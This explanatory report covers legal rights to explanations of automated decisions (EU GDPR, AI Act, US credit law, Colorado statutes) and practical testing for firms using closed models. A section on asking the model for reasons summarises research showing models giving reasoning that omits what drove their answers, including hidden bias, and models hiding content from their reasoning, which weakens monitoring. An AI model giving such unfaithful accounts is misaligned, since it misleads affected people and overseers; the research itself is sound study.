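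In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of a fully automated decision. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and contest the result.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step achieves this, because neither is short and clear enough. The controller cannot use the complexity of its process as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, but left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case. If the score CK received did differ from the one that led to her being refused the contract, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference.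 The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar question (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

A firm that builds on a closed model is not expected to list the model's billions of weights in a letter. The words "actually applied" are harder to satisfy, because a plausible account of how such systems generally work is not enough. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that the explanation must address the individual case. It also warned that it could fine companies that fail to comply.

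### When the secret belongs to someone else

A controller that considers part of the explanation a trade secret has to give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she gets to see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparable scores that the expert wanted. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, because national law may not decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

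This procedure assumes that the controller has the secret. A firm that builds on a closed model cannot hand over weights or internal test results it has never seen. The GDPR lets an authority demand information from a processor, a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. If the model provider has that role, the authority could ask it directly. But even with the weights, the provider could hardly explain one score, so the authority might learn a lot about the model and still not find out why CK was refused.

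CK brought the claim against the company that produced the score, although the phone operator had refused the contract. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court had held that a score is itself a decision if it plays a "determining role" in the outcome. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court was influenced by the fact that SCHUFA was best placed to explain the score. A small firm that calculates scores and sells them to many shops could be in the same position. If the firm only runs software on a shop's behalf, the shop is normally the controller and will pass the customer's question on to the firm.

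### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 creates a separate right to an explanation from the deployer, such as the employer that used a CV-ranking tool. It covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system with one of the Act's listed purposes, except the running of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision".

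Unlike the right CK used, the right in Article 86 does not require a fully automated decision. A recruiter who reads the shortlist and then rejects someone still owes that person an explanation. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already gives a person the same right, so someone in CK's position would probably still rely on the GDPR.

It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. It is not in the high-risk chapter that the 2026 amendment postponed, so it appears to apply from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed chapter contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so an employer could argue that the right does not cover any system yet. The postponed chapter also contains the duty to tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved, and an applicant who does not know about the system is unlikely to ask for an explanation.

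The Act does not define the "main elements" of a decision. Suppose a housing association rejects a bookkeeper whom its software ranked 43rd out of 200, and the recruiter read only the first ten applications. The association can explain the system's role without knowing anything about the model, because it knows that the ranking determined which applications the recruiter read. Her rank alone is not a reason, so the main elements would presumably include the criteria for the job and the facts that counted for or against her, such as the software finding no payroll experience in her CV.

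Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, assessed a recruitment tool that a municipality was about to adopt. They argue that the question "Why was the candidate rejected?" is about the whole hiring process, including the criteria and the competition, rather than about an algorithm. A rejected bookkeeper, for example, may have lost to ten people with more experience, which an analysis of her own CV would not reveal. They also warn that explanation software can produce misleading answers if the system does not contain the information needed to answer the question.

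The wording of Article 86 supports this view, because it refers to elements of the decision and puts the duty on the deployer, which knows less about the model than anyone else in the chain. An employer can meet a duty to explain its own process, but it depends on its supplier to explain the score. Punzi and colleagues warn that gaps in the model provider's disclosures weaken the final explanation.

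### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the pass mark of a scoring system does not satisfy Regulation B.

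The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe, in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending*, the bureau withdrew a number of other documents that month, many of them also about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and another in January 2026.

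The withdrawal did not change the act or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complex algorithms. A lender that told applicants "our model is too complex to explain" would still breach the rule as written. The federal regulator may be less likely to pursue the breach, but a small firm that sells scoring software to American lenders would be unwise to rely on that when designing its product.

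| Rule | Who has to explain | Which decisions | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | The controller | Fully automated decisions with significant effects, including scores that largely determine the outcome | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
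| US credit law | The lender | Refusals of credit and similar decisions | The specific principal reasons |

### What the firm can explain from outside

Suppose the twelve-person firm also sells software that helps phone shops check new customers. The software sends a customer's application form and bank statements to a closed model, which returns a score from 0 to 100, and the shop refuses anyone who scores below 60.

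The firm knows which documents it sent, so it can list the data that the model received. It wrote the instructions that tell the model what to look for. It also knows any rules that apply before or after the model, such as an automatic refusal for customers who already owe the shop money. If such a rule caused the refusal, the firm can explain it simply and completely without referring to the model.

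The firm and the shop can also check how much the score affects decisions in practice by counting how often staff overrule it. If staff overruled three of the last 400 refusals, the shop should not tell customers that an employee makes the decision with some help from software. A score that staff almost never overrule probably also plays the "determining role" that brings it under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

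The remaining question is why this customer got a 52. The firm can investigate this by changing one item in the application at a time and running it through the product again, which gives the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested.

The same application can get slightly different scores each time, so the firm should send every version more than once. Suppose single scores typically vary by 4 points (the standard deviation) and the firm sends each version 20 times. The uncertainty in the difference between two averages is then 4 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 1.3 points, and a difference of less than about 2.5 points (1.96 × 1.3) could easily be chance. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

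| Change to the application | Average score | Difference | Reaches 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | | No |
| No missed payments in the past year, instead of two | 63 | +11 | Yes |
| Three years at the current address, instead of five months | 58 | +6 | No |
| A postcode in a wealthier district | 57 | +5 | No |
| Monthly income of €1,750, instead of €1,450 | 55 | +3 | No |
| Aged 43, instead of 23 | 53 | +1 | No |
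| Three years at the address and an income of €1,750 | 59 | +7 | No |

The shop can now tell the customer that the two missed payments counted most and that she would have passed without them. It can add that a longer time at her address or a higher income would have raised her score, but not enough to pass. The separate effects of those two changes add up to a score of 61, a pass, but testing both together gave 59, a fail. The firm therefore has to test a combination of changes before making any promise about it.

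The postcode moved the score by 5 points, so a letter that left it out would not describe the principles actually applied, but including it would mean telling the customer that she lost points for living in a poor district. It is better to find this effect before the sale and remove the postcode from the model's inputs, though other details, such as the branch of her bank, may still reveal the district.

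Scores also vary between runs. If they follow a bell curve, the original application would reach 60 by chance about once in 44 attempts. A customer whose average is 58 would pass in about 31% of attempts, so chance would be part of the true reason for her refusal. The firm can reduce the effect of chance by averaging several scores before comparing the result with the pass mark.

Testing all seven versions takes 140 requests, which cost about $2 even with an expensive model. The firm should run the tests on the day of the refusal and keep the results. A customer may ask for an explanation months later, after the provider has retired the model version that scored her, and tests on its successor would not explain her refusal.

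An honest letter should reflect the limits of these tests. Like the paired CVs, they miss the effect of any detail that nobody thought to change. A changed figure can also contradict the rest of the file. If the form gives an income of €1,750 and the bank statements still show €1,450, the model may react to the contradiction instead of the income. The tests don't show how the model combined the details it read. They show which changes would have altered the result, which is often more useful to a person who wants to contest the decision or apply again.

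### Asking the model for its reasons

It would be much easier to have the software send the application back to the model with the score and ask for three reasons. But the model would write the same kind of polite, specific and well-written paragraph about any refused application, whatever produced the score.

A model's explanation of its answer can differ from the process that produced it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, which was correct, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method also gives the right answer, but it was not the one the model had used.

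The reasoning a model writes before it answers can influence the answer, which makes it better evidence of why the model answered as it did than an account written afterwards. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested how complete this reasoning is by giving two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

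Hints planted by researchers are artificial, but similar gaps appear without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then separately asked the reverse. Some models tended to answer yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The better models rarely contradicted themselves in this way, but the same Claude model left out most of the hints in the other experiment, so a low rate on one kind of test evidently does not carry over to another.

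For a firm that ranks applicants, the most relevant experiment is in *Race and Gender Bias As An Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* (2025). Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview candidates and added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. An employer that copied it into rejection letters would have given reasons that sounded fair but omitted something that affected the outcome.

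Written reasoning may be more trustworthy when the task is hard. A model that cannot solve a problem in one go has to write down intermediate steps and use them, so the text contains at least part of the reasoning that produced the answer. A model can use a hint without writing down any steps. Scoring a phone application is probably closer to using a hint than to solving a hard problem, since a trained employee could do it in a few minutes.

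Models can also solve a growing range of problems without written steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, finds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. The best earlier model tested had reached about six minutes.

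Ward, Gould and Woodruff find the same trend on a wider range of tasks. Their paper, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that the length of task that models can finish without a chain of thought (written reasoning) has doubled roughly every year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this length at probably 15 to 40 minutes for the new model. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks.

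These results show what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but they don't measure how often its written reasons are false. They weaken the argument from hard tasks, because a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing hardly needs to write out its reasoning about a phone contract. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

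If a closed model returns only a summary of its reasoning, the firm would be giving the person refused a second model's summary of reasoning that may already be an incomplete account of why they were refused.

The firm can still use the model's stated reasons as suggestions to test. Suppose the model attributes the score of 52 to the customer's low income. The table shows that €300 more a month would have added 3 points and left her below the pass mark, but without the missed payments she would have passed. A letter that blamed her income would be misleading, and an American lender that sent it would not have given the principal reason. If the model names a factor the firm had not tested, such as frequent cash withdrawals, the firm can test that too. It should send the customer only the reasons that its tests support.

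### Letting a written rule decide

The firm could also avoid most of the difficulty by taking the decision away from the model. The model would extract facts from the bank statements, as in the alternative design for the CV tool, and the firm would decide by applying a short rule that anyone can read. For a contract at €10 a month, the rule might be to refuse customers with more than one missed payment in the past year.

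The shop could then write that it refused the contract because the statements show missed payments on 3 March and 9 June, and it allows only one. This explanation is short, true of the individual case, and needs no experiments. The customer can also use it to contest the refusal. If the 9 June payment failed because her landlord had closed his account, she can send proof and have the decision changed.

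The model will still make errors when it extracts facts, but people can see them, unlike errors hidden inside a score. If the model extracts eight facts per application and gets each one right 98% of the time, about 15% of applications will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98⁸), assuming that the errors are independent. That is a lot for a process that decides who gets a phone. If the letter lists the facts, a customer will usually notice a missed payment that never happened. The firm can also link each fact to the line in the statement it came from, so that an employee can check it in seconds.

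The design fails if a field that is meant to record a fact records the model's judgement instead. Two careful readers would agree on "Number of missed payments", but "Stable finances: yes or no" is a credit decision that the model has made in a way the firm cannot inspect, and a readable rule that depends on it does not explain the refusal. The firm can test for this by giving the same twenty files to two employees and seeing whether they fill in the fields alike.

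Rules also have drawbacks. A model that processes the whole file may take into account that a customer missed two payments during a hospital stay and has paid on time ever since, which a simple rule ignores. The loss of accuracy varies. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that simple, readable models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, and credit data are a standard example. The argument is weaker for free text such as cover letters, where the main task is deciding which facts to extract. Written rules are also easier to game, since a customer who knows the limit can choose which month's statements to send.

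For a refusal of credit or a job, these drawbacks seem worth accepting in most cases, because the person cannot use their right to contest the decision without knowing what it was. An employee can review unusual cases, take into account circumstances such as a hospital stay, and record that they did so.

The same design would help with the repair letters, although Article 86 does not cover them. The model could extract whether the heating works and whether a baby lives in the flat, and a rule could assign a 5 whenever the heating is broken and there is a baby. If the tenant wrote only "die Kleine friert" ("the little one is freezing") and the model missed the baby, the record would show "baby: not mentioned" beside the rating of 2. The tenant would then know why she waited nine days for a boiler repair, and the firm would know which sentence to add to its tests.

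## Medical software and bank models with parts the firm cannot open

Long before language models, medical device makers were using operating systems and code libraries written by others for other purposes, and banks were buying credit models whose formulas the sellers kept secret. Both fields have routines for using such parts without opening them, and a firm of twelve people would have the resources to copy some of them.

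### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, calls such parts "software of unknown provenance". The definition, quoted in Innolitics' *Off-the-Shelf Software*, covers software that is already generally available and was not developed for use in a medical device. A firm's own old code can also count if the firm lacks adequate records of its development. Chen (2026), in *SOUP IEC 62304 Compliance Guide for Medical Device Manufacturers*, lists operating systems, encryption modules and database engines as typical examples, so almost every device with software contains some. A general-purpose language model seems to fit the definition too.

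The device maker has to write down what it needs the part to do, list the conditions under which the part works, review the faults its maker has published, and design the device so that a failure of the part does not affect the patient. More of these steps apply when a failure could do more harm. The device maker does not have to find out how the part was made.

Suppose a small firm sells software that uses a closed model to turn hospital discharge letters into draft medicine lists for a nurse to confirm. The firm can require its database to return every saved record unchanged, but no language model can guarantee that it will copy every dose correctly. The firm therefore has to accept an error rate, such as one wrong dose in 1,000, and needs about 3,000 test doses without an error to support that figure.

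The firm also has to specify what the model must not do, such as fill in a usual dose that the letter omits. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, argue that general-purpose models make it harder to apply the normal method of managing device risks, which starts from a defined intended use and works forward to what could go wrong. The British regulator, the MHRA, says in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* that without guardrails, a language model does not always write what the manufacturer intends.

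The firm can easily list the conditions for an ordinary library, which needs a certain processor, memory and operating system. For the model, the firm can record the exact version, the settings, the instructions, the longest letter the model accepts and the need for an internet connection. However, the firm cannot record the conditions on the provider's servers, where Anthropic's faults of 2025 arose.

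The review of published faults works worst. A popular open-source database has a public list of numbered bugs, each tied to particular versions and often to a repair. A firm that builds on a language model has only a model card, a status page and a change log. Misreading "0.5 mg" as "5 mg" also differs from an ordinary bug because its frequency depends on the letter and the instructions. The review covers only faults that the supplier publishes, so a firm whose supplier publishes none can complete it without learning anything. The firm should therefore keep its own list of wrong answers and rerun every entry whenever the model or the instructions change.

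### Containing a failure

Under IEC 62304, device makers classifying software by how dangerous it is must assume it will fail instead of estimating how likely failure is. This approach suits language models because tests through an interface cannot rule out rare failures.

The firm with the medicine lists could add a program that checks whether each medicine and dose appears in the letter and whether the dose is below the maximum in a pharmacy table. If a check fails, the program leaves the field blank for the nurse. If the model gets 1% of doses wrong, the program catches 70% of these errors, and the nurse catches 80% of the rest, then six wrong doses in 10,000 go undetected (0.01 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0006).

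The errors that the program misses are the plausible ones, though, and the nurse may overlook those more easily. If she catches only 40% of them, 18 wrong doses in 10,000 get through, three times as many as if she caught 80%. Before the sale, the firm can measure how many of these errors nurses catch by asking them to check invented letters with errors planted in the drafts.

UpDoc, an American product for people who take insulin, uses a stricter separation. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* describes one service that talks with the patient and logs blood glucose, meals and symptoms, and a separate service that carries out dosing instructions set by a physician. The US Food and Drug Administration issued its clearance letter in December 2025, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. This design keeps the language model from inventing a dosing rule, but a wrong entry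 could still do harm. If a patient reported a blood glucose of 80 and the model logged 180, the physician's rule would produce the dose for 180. Reading the value directly from the glucose meter would avoid this error.

### Auditors disagree about rented models

In the EU, all but the lowest-risk medical software generally needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that checks devices before sale. Makers usually freeze the model's weights and treat any change to them as a new release, according to Oliver Eidel, a consultant who helped get an early machine-learning device certified, in OpenRegulatory's *Can You Use the OpenAI API In Your Medical Device?* (2025). He says auditors often let makers release an update without their involvement if only the weights have changed and the device does better on its test set.

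Eidel expected this to work for a closed model as well, because the customer can request a dated version. He thought model retirement was a bigger problem, since a model may become unavailable after two years while medical devices change slowly. The device maker would then have to switch to a newer model, repeat its tests and release the device again. EU device law arguably lets a maker agree in advance with its notified body on a range of later changes, which could include switching models.

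A senior person at a notified body told Eidel informally that companies could not, for now, use external model APIs in a device, because the provider might change the weights, shorten answers when it ran short of capacity, or end the business relationship. Other auditors later wrote to him and disagreed with one another. Some treat an externally hosted model like any other library, which can also go offline or lose its maintainers, and recommend extensive logging. Others reject it because the manufacturer must control the whole development process. Eidel, a consultant who mocks the stricter auditors, passed on these opinions anonymously, so they do not show which view is more common. A small firm would do well to ask its notified body before writing any code.

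Eidel considers it very unlikely that a provider would alter a dated version of a model. The stricter auditors have a better case than he allows, because the faults at Anthropic made answers worse without changing the weights. Their remedy is to run a model on the firm's own machines, but Eidel points out that such a model often performs worse than the best closed ones, and that a part-time engineer will probably not keep it online as reliably as a large provider would. In a device that suggests diagnoses, a weaker model puts patients at risk.

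### A certified device and what its makers disclosed

A notified body has certified Prof. Valmed, a German product that uses a large language model to help doctors with diagnosis and treatment. *Medical co-pilot* (2025), an announcement by VDE, the engineering association that advised the company, calls it the first AI tool for clinical decision support certified in class IIb. Class IIb is a medium-high risk class, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*.

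The product searches a database of validated medical sources and shows references with each answer. A doctor who compares the advice with its source can catch an invented answer. The references help less when the search misses a relevant source. If it fails to find the guideline for patients with weak kidneys, the advice may be wrong for such a patient even if every sentence matches its reference.

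VDE discloses much less about the tests. AIQ, a testing centre founded by VDE and the state of Hesse, developed the software for Prof. Valmed and also tested it. VDE (2024) reported a year earlier that AIQ was validating the product for approval. VDE calls the testing rigorous but does not report how many questions AIQ asked, how often the answers were wrong or how they compared with doctors' answers. The notified body's review matters more because AIQ tested software it had built, but VDE does not name that body.

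VDE also does not name the language model or explain what happens when it changes. So its announcement does not show whether Prof. Valmed rents a closed model or runs an open-weight one, and the certificate does not settle the auditors' dispute about interfaces. The notified body should have seen more than the public. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, a summary of the notified bodies' guideline, AI devices always need validation, and notified bodies review it as part of the technical documentation.

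T-Systems, which offers Prof. Valmed, describes it as a certified "large language model" in *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment*. iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark* is more careful and reports that the instructions for use place the software in class IIb. The certificate covers a device with a particular intended purpose, so another firm that built on the same model would have to get its own product certified.

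### What American supervisors asked of bank models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, and they buy many of these models from vendors. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7 (OCC, 2011). It applied the same principles to vendor models as to a bank's own, with some changes for parts the vendor kept secret.

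Banks were to require the vendor to provide evidence of the model's design and intended use, test results, and a clear statement of its limits. They were also to find out what data the vendor had used and whether it reflected the bank's own customers. Each bank then had to validate its own use of the model. A bank that could not see the code was to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs to see how the output moves, and on benchmarking, which compares the output with another model's. The OCC warned that a close match with a benchmark could falsely reassure a bank.

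The bank also had to compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own customers. Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 2% of 5,000 borrowers, or about 100, will default within a year. If the prediction is right and borrowers default independently, the number of defaults would usually fall between 81 and 119 (100 ± 1.96 × √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)). If 150 default, the bank can tell that the prediction was wrong for these customers without knowing the formula, but it still has to work out whether the model or a recession caused the error.

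A language model's rating of 52 out of 100 for an application does not give the probability that the applicant will fail to pay. To estimate that probability from the rating, a firm would first have to record how often customers with each score later failed to pay, which it can do only for those it accepted.

Two other practices from 2011 apply easily to language models. Banks were to track how often staff overrode a model, because a high rate often means the model needs revision. They were also to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and plan for the vendor closing or either side ending the contract.

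### The 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
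|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the vendor | Banks should require evidence on design and use, test results and limits | Banks should understand the model's design, development data and performance |
| Testing | Banks validate their own use | Bank staff or outsiders validate the product |
| Monitoring | Banks use their own outcomes; vendors also monitor and inform clients | Banks monitor the model and analyse outcomes |
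| Loss of the vendor | Contingency plans and in-house knowledge | Not in the section on vendors |
| Generative AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the expectations for vendor models "streamlined". The more important change for banks may be that supervisors will not criticise them merely for departing from the guidance, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

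The exclusion depends on the technology, not the decision. The guidance covers a conventional statistical model that a bank buys to score loan applications, but not a language model that scores the same applications, for which the bank must work out suitable controls itself. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving such questions to bankers. In April, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of generative AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

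The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) now calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and vendor risk is one of its sixteen components. It matches controls to the possible consequences of a failure, so a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

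Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that examiners may adapt some of the older principles to models that a third party runs or continuously updates. But the framework creates no requirements for banks, and only the OCC issued it. OCC examiners therefore look at generative AI, but no document from these agencies has replaced the 2011 instruction to demand evidence from the vendor of such a model.

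### What a small firm can copy

The twelve-person firm with the repair-letter software can write requirements for the model, keep its own fault list and contain failures without anyone's permission. It can also check the ratings against real outcomes, as the banks do, if plumbers record after each visit how urgent the fault was. The check should include some low-rated letters, because the error the firm most needs to find is a serious fault that waits nine days.

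An exit plan is cheap too. Every month, the firm can run its 300 test letters through another supplier's model, with separate instructions written for that model, for at most a few dollars in model fees. The replacement should run on a different cloud host so that one outage does not stop both models. This plan lets the firm survive a sudden suspension, but the firm may still have to accept a worse model when its supplier retires a good one.

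Independent review is harder for a small firm to copy. A large bank can have separate staff challenge a model's developers, and a notified body can refuse to certify medical software. In a twelve-person firm, the person who wrote the instructions may also run the tests. Two small firms could review each other's test plans and results, but neither could stop the other from selling a faulty product.

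How much evidence a firm can get from its supplier depends mostly on bargaining power. Under the 2011 guidance, every supervised bank had the same reason to ask a vendor the same questions, and a vendor that refused risked losing many customers. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied heavily on the guidance. Small banks are in a weak position even with a supervisor behind them. In a November 2025 request for information, the OCC acknowledged that consolidation among essential suppliers, including AI suppliers, can reduce many community banks' negotiating power and leave them with burdensome contract terms. A software firm without a supervisor has even less bargaining power.

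If the small firm sells to a bank, it has to answer the bank's questions about a model it cannot inspect. The bank may also want answers from the model provider. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) reports that banks want clearer limits on their responsibility for directly supervising their suppliers' suppliers. One practical solution is to run the firm's software on the bank's own account with the model provider. The bank then has a direct contract under which it can ask for evidence, and a large bank is more likely to get it than a firm of twelve people. The firm would have to test its product on whichever model version the bank chooses.

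## Colorado's rules for developers and small deployers

In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have entitled businesses using AI for important decisions to documents from the companies that developed it, without having to bargain for them. In May 2026, the state passed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws divide duties between "developers" and "deployers". A deployer uses an AI system, as in the EU. Colorado's developers include firms that the EU's AI Act calls providers of AI systems. If the twelve-person firm sells its CV-ranking tool to a Denver landlord with 30 employees, the firm is the developer and the landlord is the deployer.

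### What the 2024 act asked of each side

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one. Such decisions concern education, jobs, loans, insurance, health care, housing, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination by these systems. A company that carried out the act's more specific duties was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

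Most of the developer's specific duties concerned documents. It had to give the deployer

- the system's purpose, its foreseeable uses and its known harmful uses,
- a summary of the types of training data, and how the developer had checked them for bias,
- the limitations and risks of discrimination that it knew of or could reasonably foresee,
- an account of how it had evaluated the system and reduced those risks before the sale, and
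- instructions for using and monitoring the system.

The developer could withhold trade secrets. If the developer found that its system had probably discriminated against people, or a deployer credibly reported that the system had done so, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

The landlord, as deployer, would have had to run a risk-management programme, publish a summary of its systems and write an impact assessment every year. The assessment would have had to cover what the landlord could reasonably know about the tool's purpose, risks of discrimination, measured performance and limits. The landlord would also have had to tell applicants about the tool before making a decision, and give those it rejected the main reasons, including how far the tool had contributed, and a chance to correct wrong data and appeal.

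### The exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees

Under the Colorado General Assembly's final text, a deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk-management programme, the impact assessment and the published summary if it met three conditions. It could not train the system on its own data, and it had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed. It also had to show consumers any impact assessment the developer had completed and passed on, if that assessment contained much the same information as the deployer's own would have.

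The idea was sensible because the landlord, which hires one bookkeeper every few years, could not test the tool properly, whereas the firm that built it could write one assessment for all its customers. But the act did not require developers to write impact assessments, only to supply, as far as feasible, the information a deployer needed to write one, for example in a model card. If the firm wrote no assessment, the landlord could argue that it had nothing to pass on and was still exempt, and then nobody would have assessed the tool.

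Another condition was badly drafted. It required a system that "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. Read literally, this excluded a tool built on a fixed version of a model, because such a tool learns nothing after the sale. The legislators probably meant only that any later learning must not use the deployer's data.

The exemption covered only deployers, so the twelve-person firm did not qualify, although it was smaller than its customer. The landlord still owed reasonable care and had to give applicants notices, reasons and a way to appeal.

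### Who was the developer of a product built on another company's model

The 2024 act defined a developer as a business that develops an AI system, or that deliberately changes one in a way that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. The twelve-person firm fitted both descriptions because it had built the CV tool and had instructed a general-purpose model to rank applicants, which creates such a risk.

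It was less clear whether the model's maker was also a developer of the tool. The bill the Colorado General Assembly first considered had a separate section on general-purpose models that resembled the AI Act. It required the makers of these models to tell companies that built on them about the models' capabilities and limitations, training process, main design choices and data, including how the makers had looked for biases. The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, removed these provisions before the bill passed, according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis signs final bills in substantial portfolio of technology regulations* (2024).

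The act as passed still required a developer of a high-risk system to give its documents to the deployer "or other developer" of that system. The firm could have argued that the model did the ranking, which made the model's maker another developer of the CV tool. The maker could have replied that it had developed a general-purpose model, which only the firm had turned into a hiring tool. The maker probably had the better case, since legislators had deleted the section written for companies like it.

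The firm would have owed the landlord a summary of the training data and an account of how someone had checked the data for bias, but it would have had no secure right to get either from the only company that had the information.

### Postponement, court order and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. Its main duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. Attempts to amend the act failed in 2025 (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). In a special session that August, lawmakers passed SB25B-004, which postponed the duties to 30 June 2026 (Werner, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, 2024, since updated).

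Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser promised not to enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Polis signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), on 14 May.

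Under the official text, the duties of the 2024 act seem to have begun on 30 June 2026 and to last until the end of the year, because section 5 of the new act delays most of its provisions, including the repeal of the old ones, until 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded instead that the 2024 act "will not take effect". The practical risk for a small firm is low, because only the attorney general can enforce the duties.

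Some parts of the new act took effect at once, including the attorney general's duty to adopt rules by 1 January on refusal notices and on correction and human review. The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules on 11 August, issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Companies may therefore get the final rules only weeks or days before they have to follow them.

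### What survived in the 2026 act

The new act covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, for example by scoring or ranking people. It clearly covers the CV tool but probably not the repair-letter software, because it excludes routine processes such as customer service triage.

| Deployer's duty | 2024 act | 2024 act, under 50 employees and exempt | 2026 act, any size |
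|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No, though other discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programme | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No, but must show consumers any suitable one from the developer | No |
| Published summary of systems | Yes | No | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
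| Information after a refusal | Principal reasons | Principal reasons | Description of the decision and the tool's role, within 30 days |
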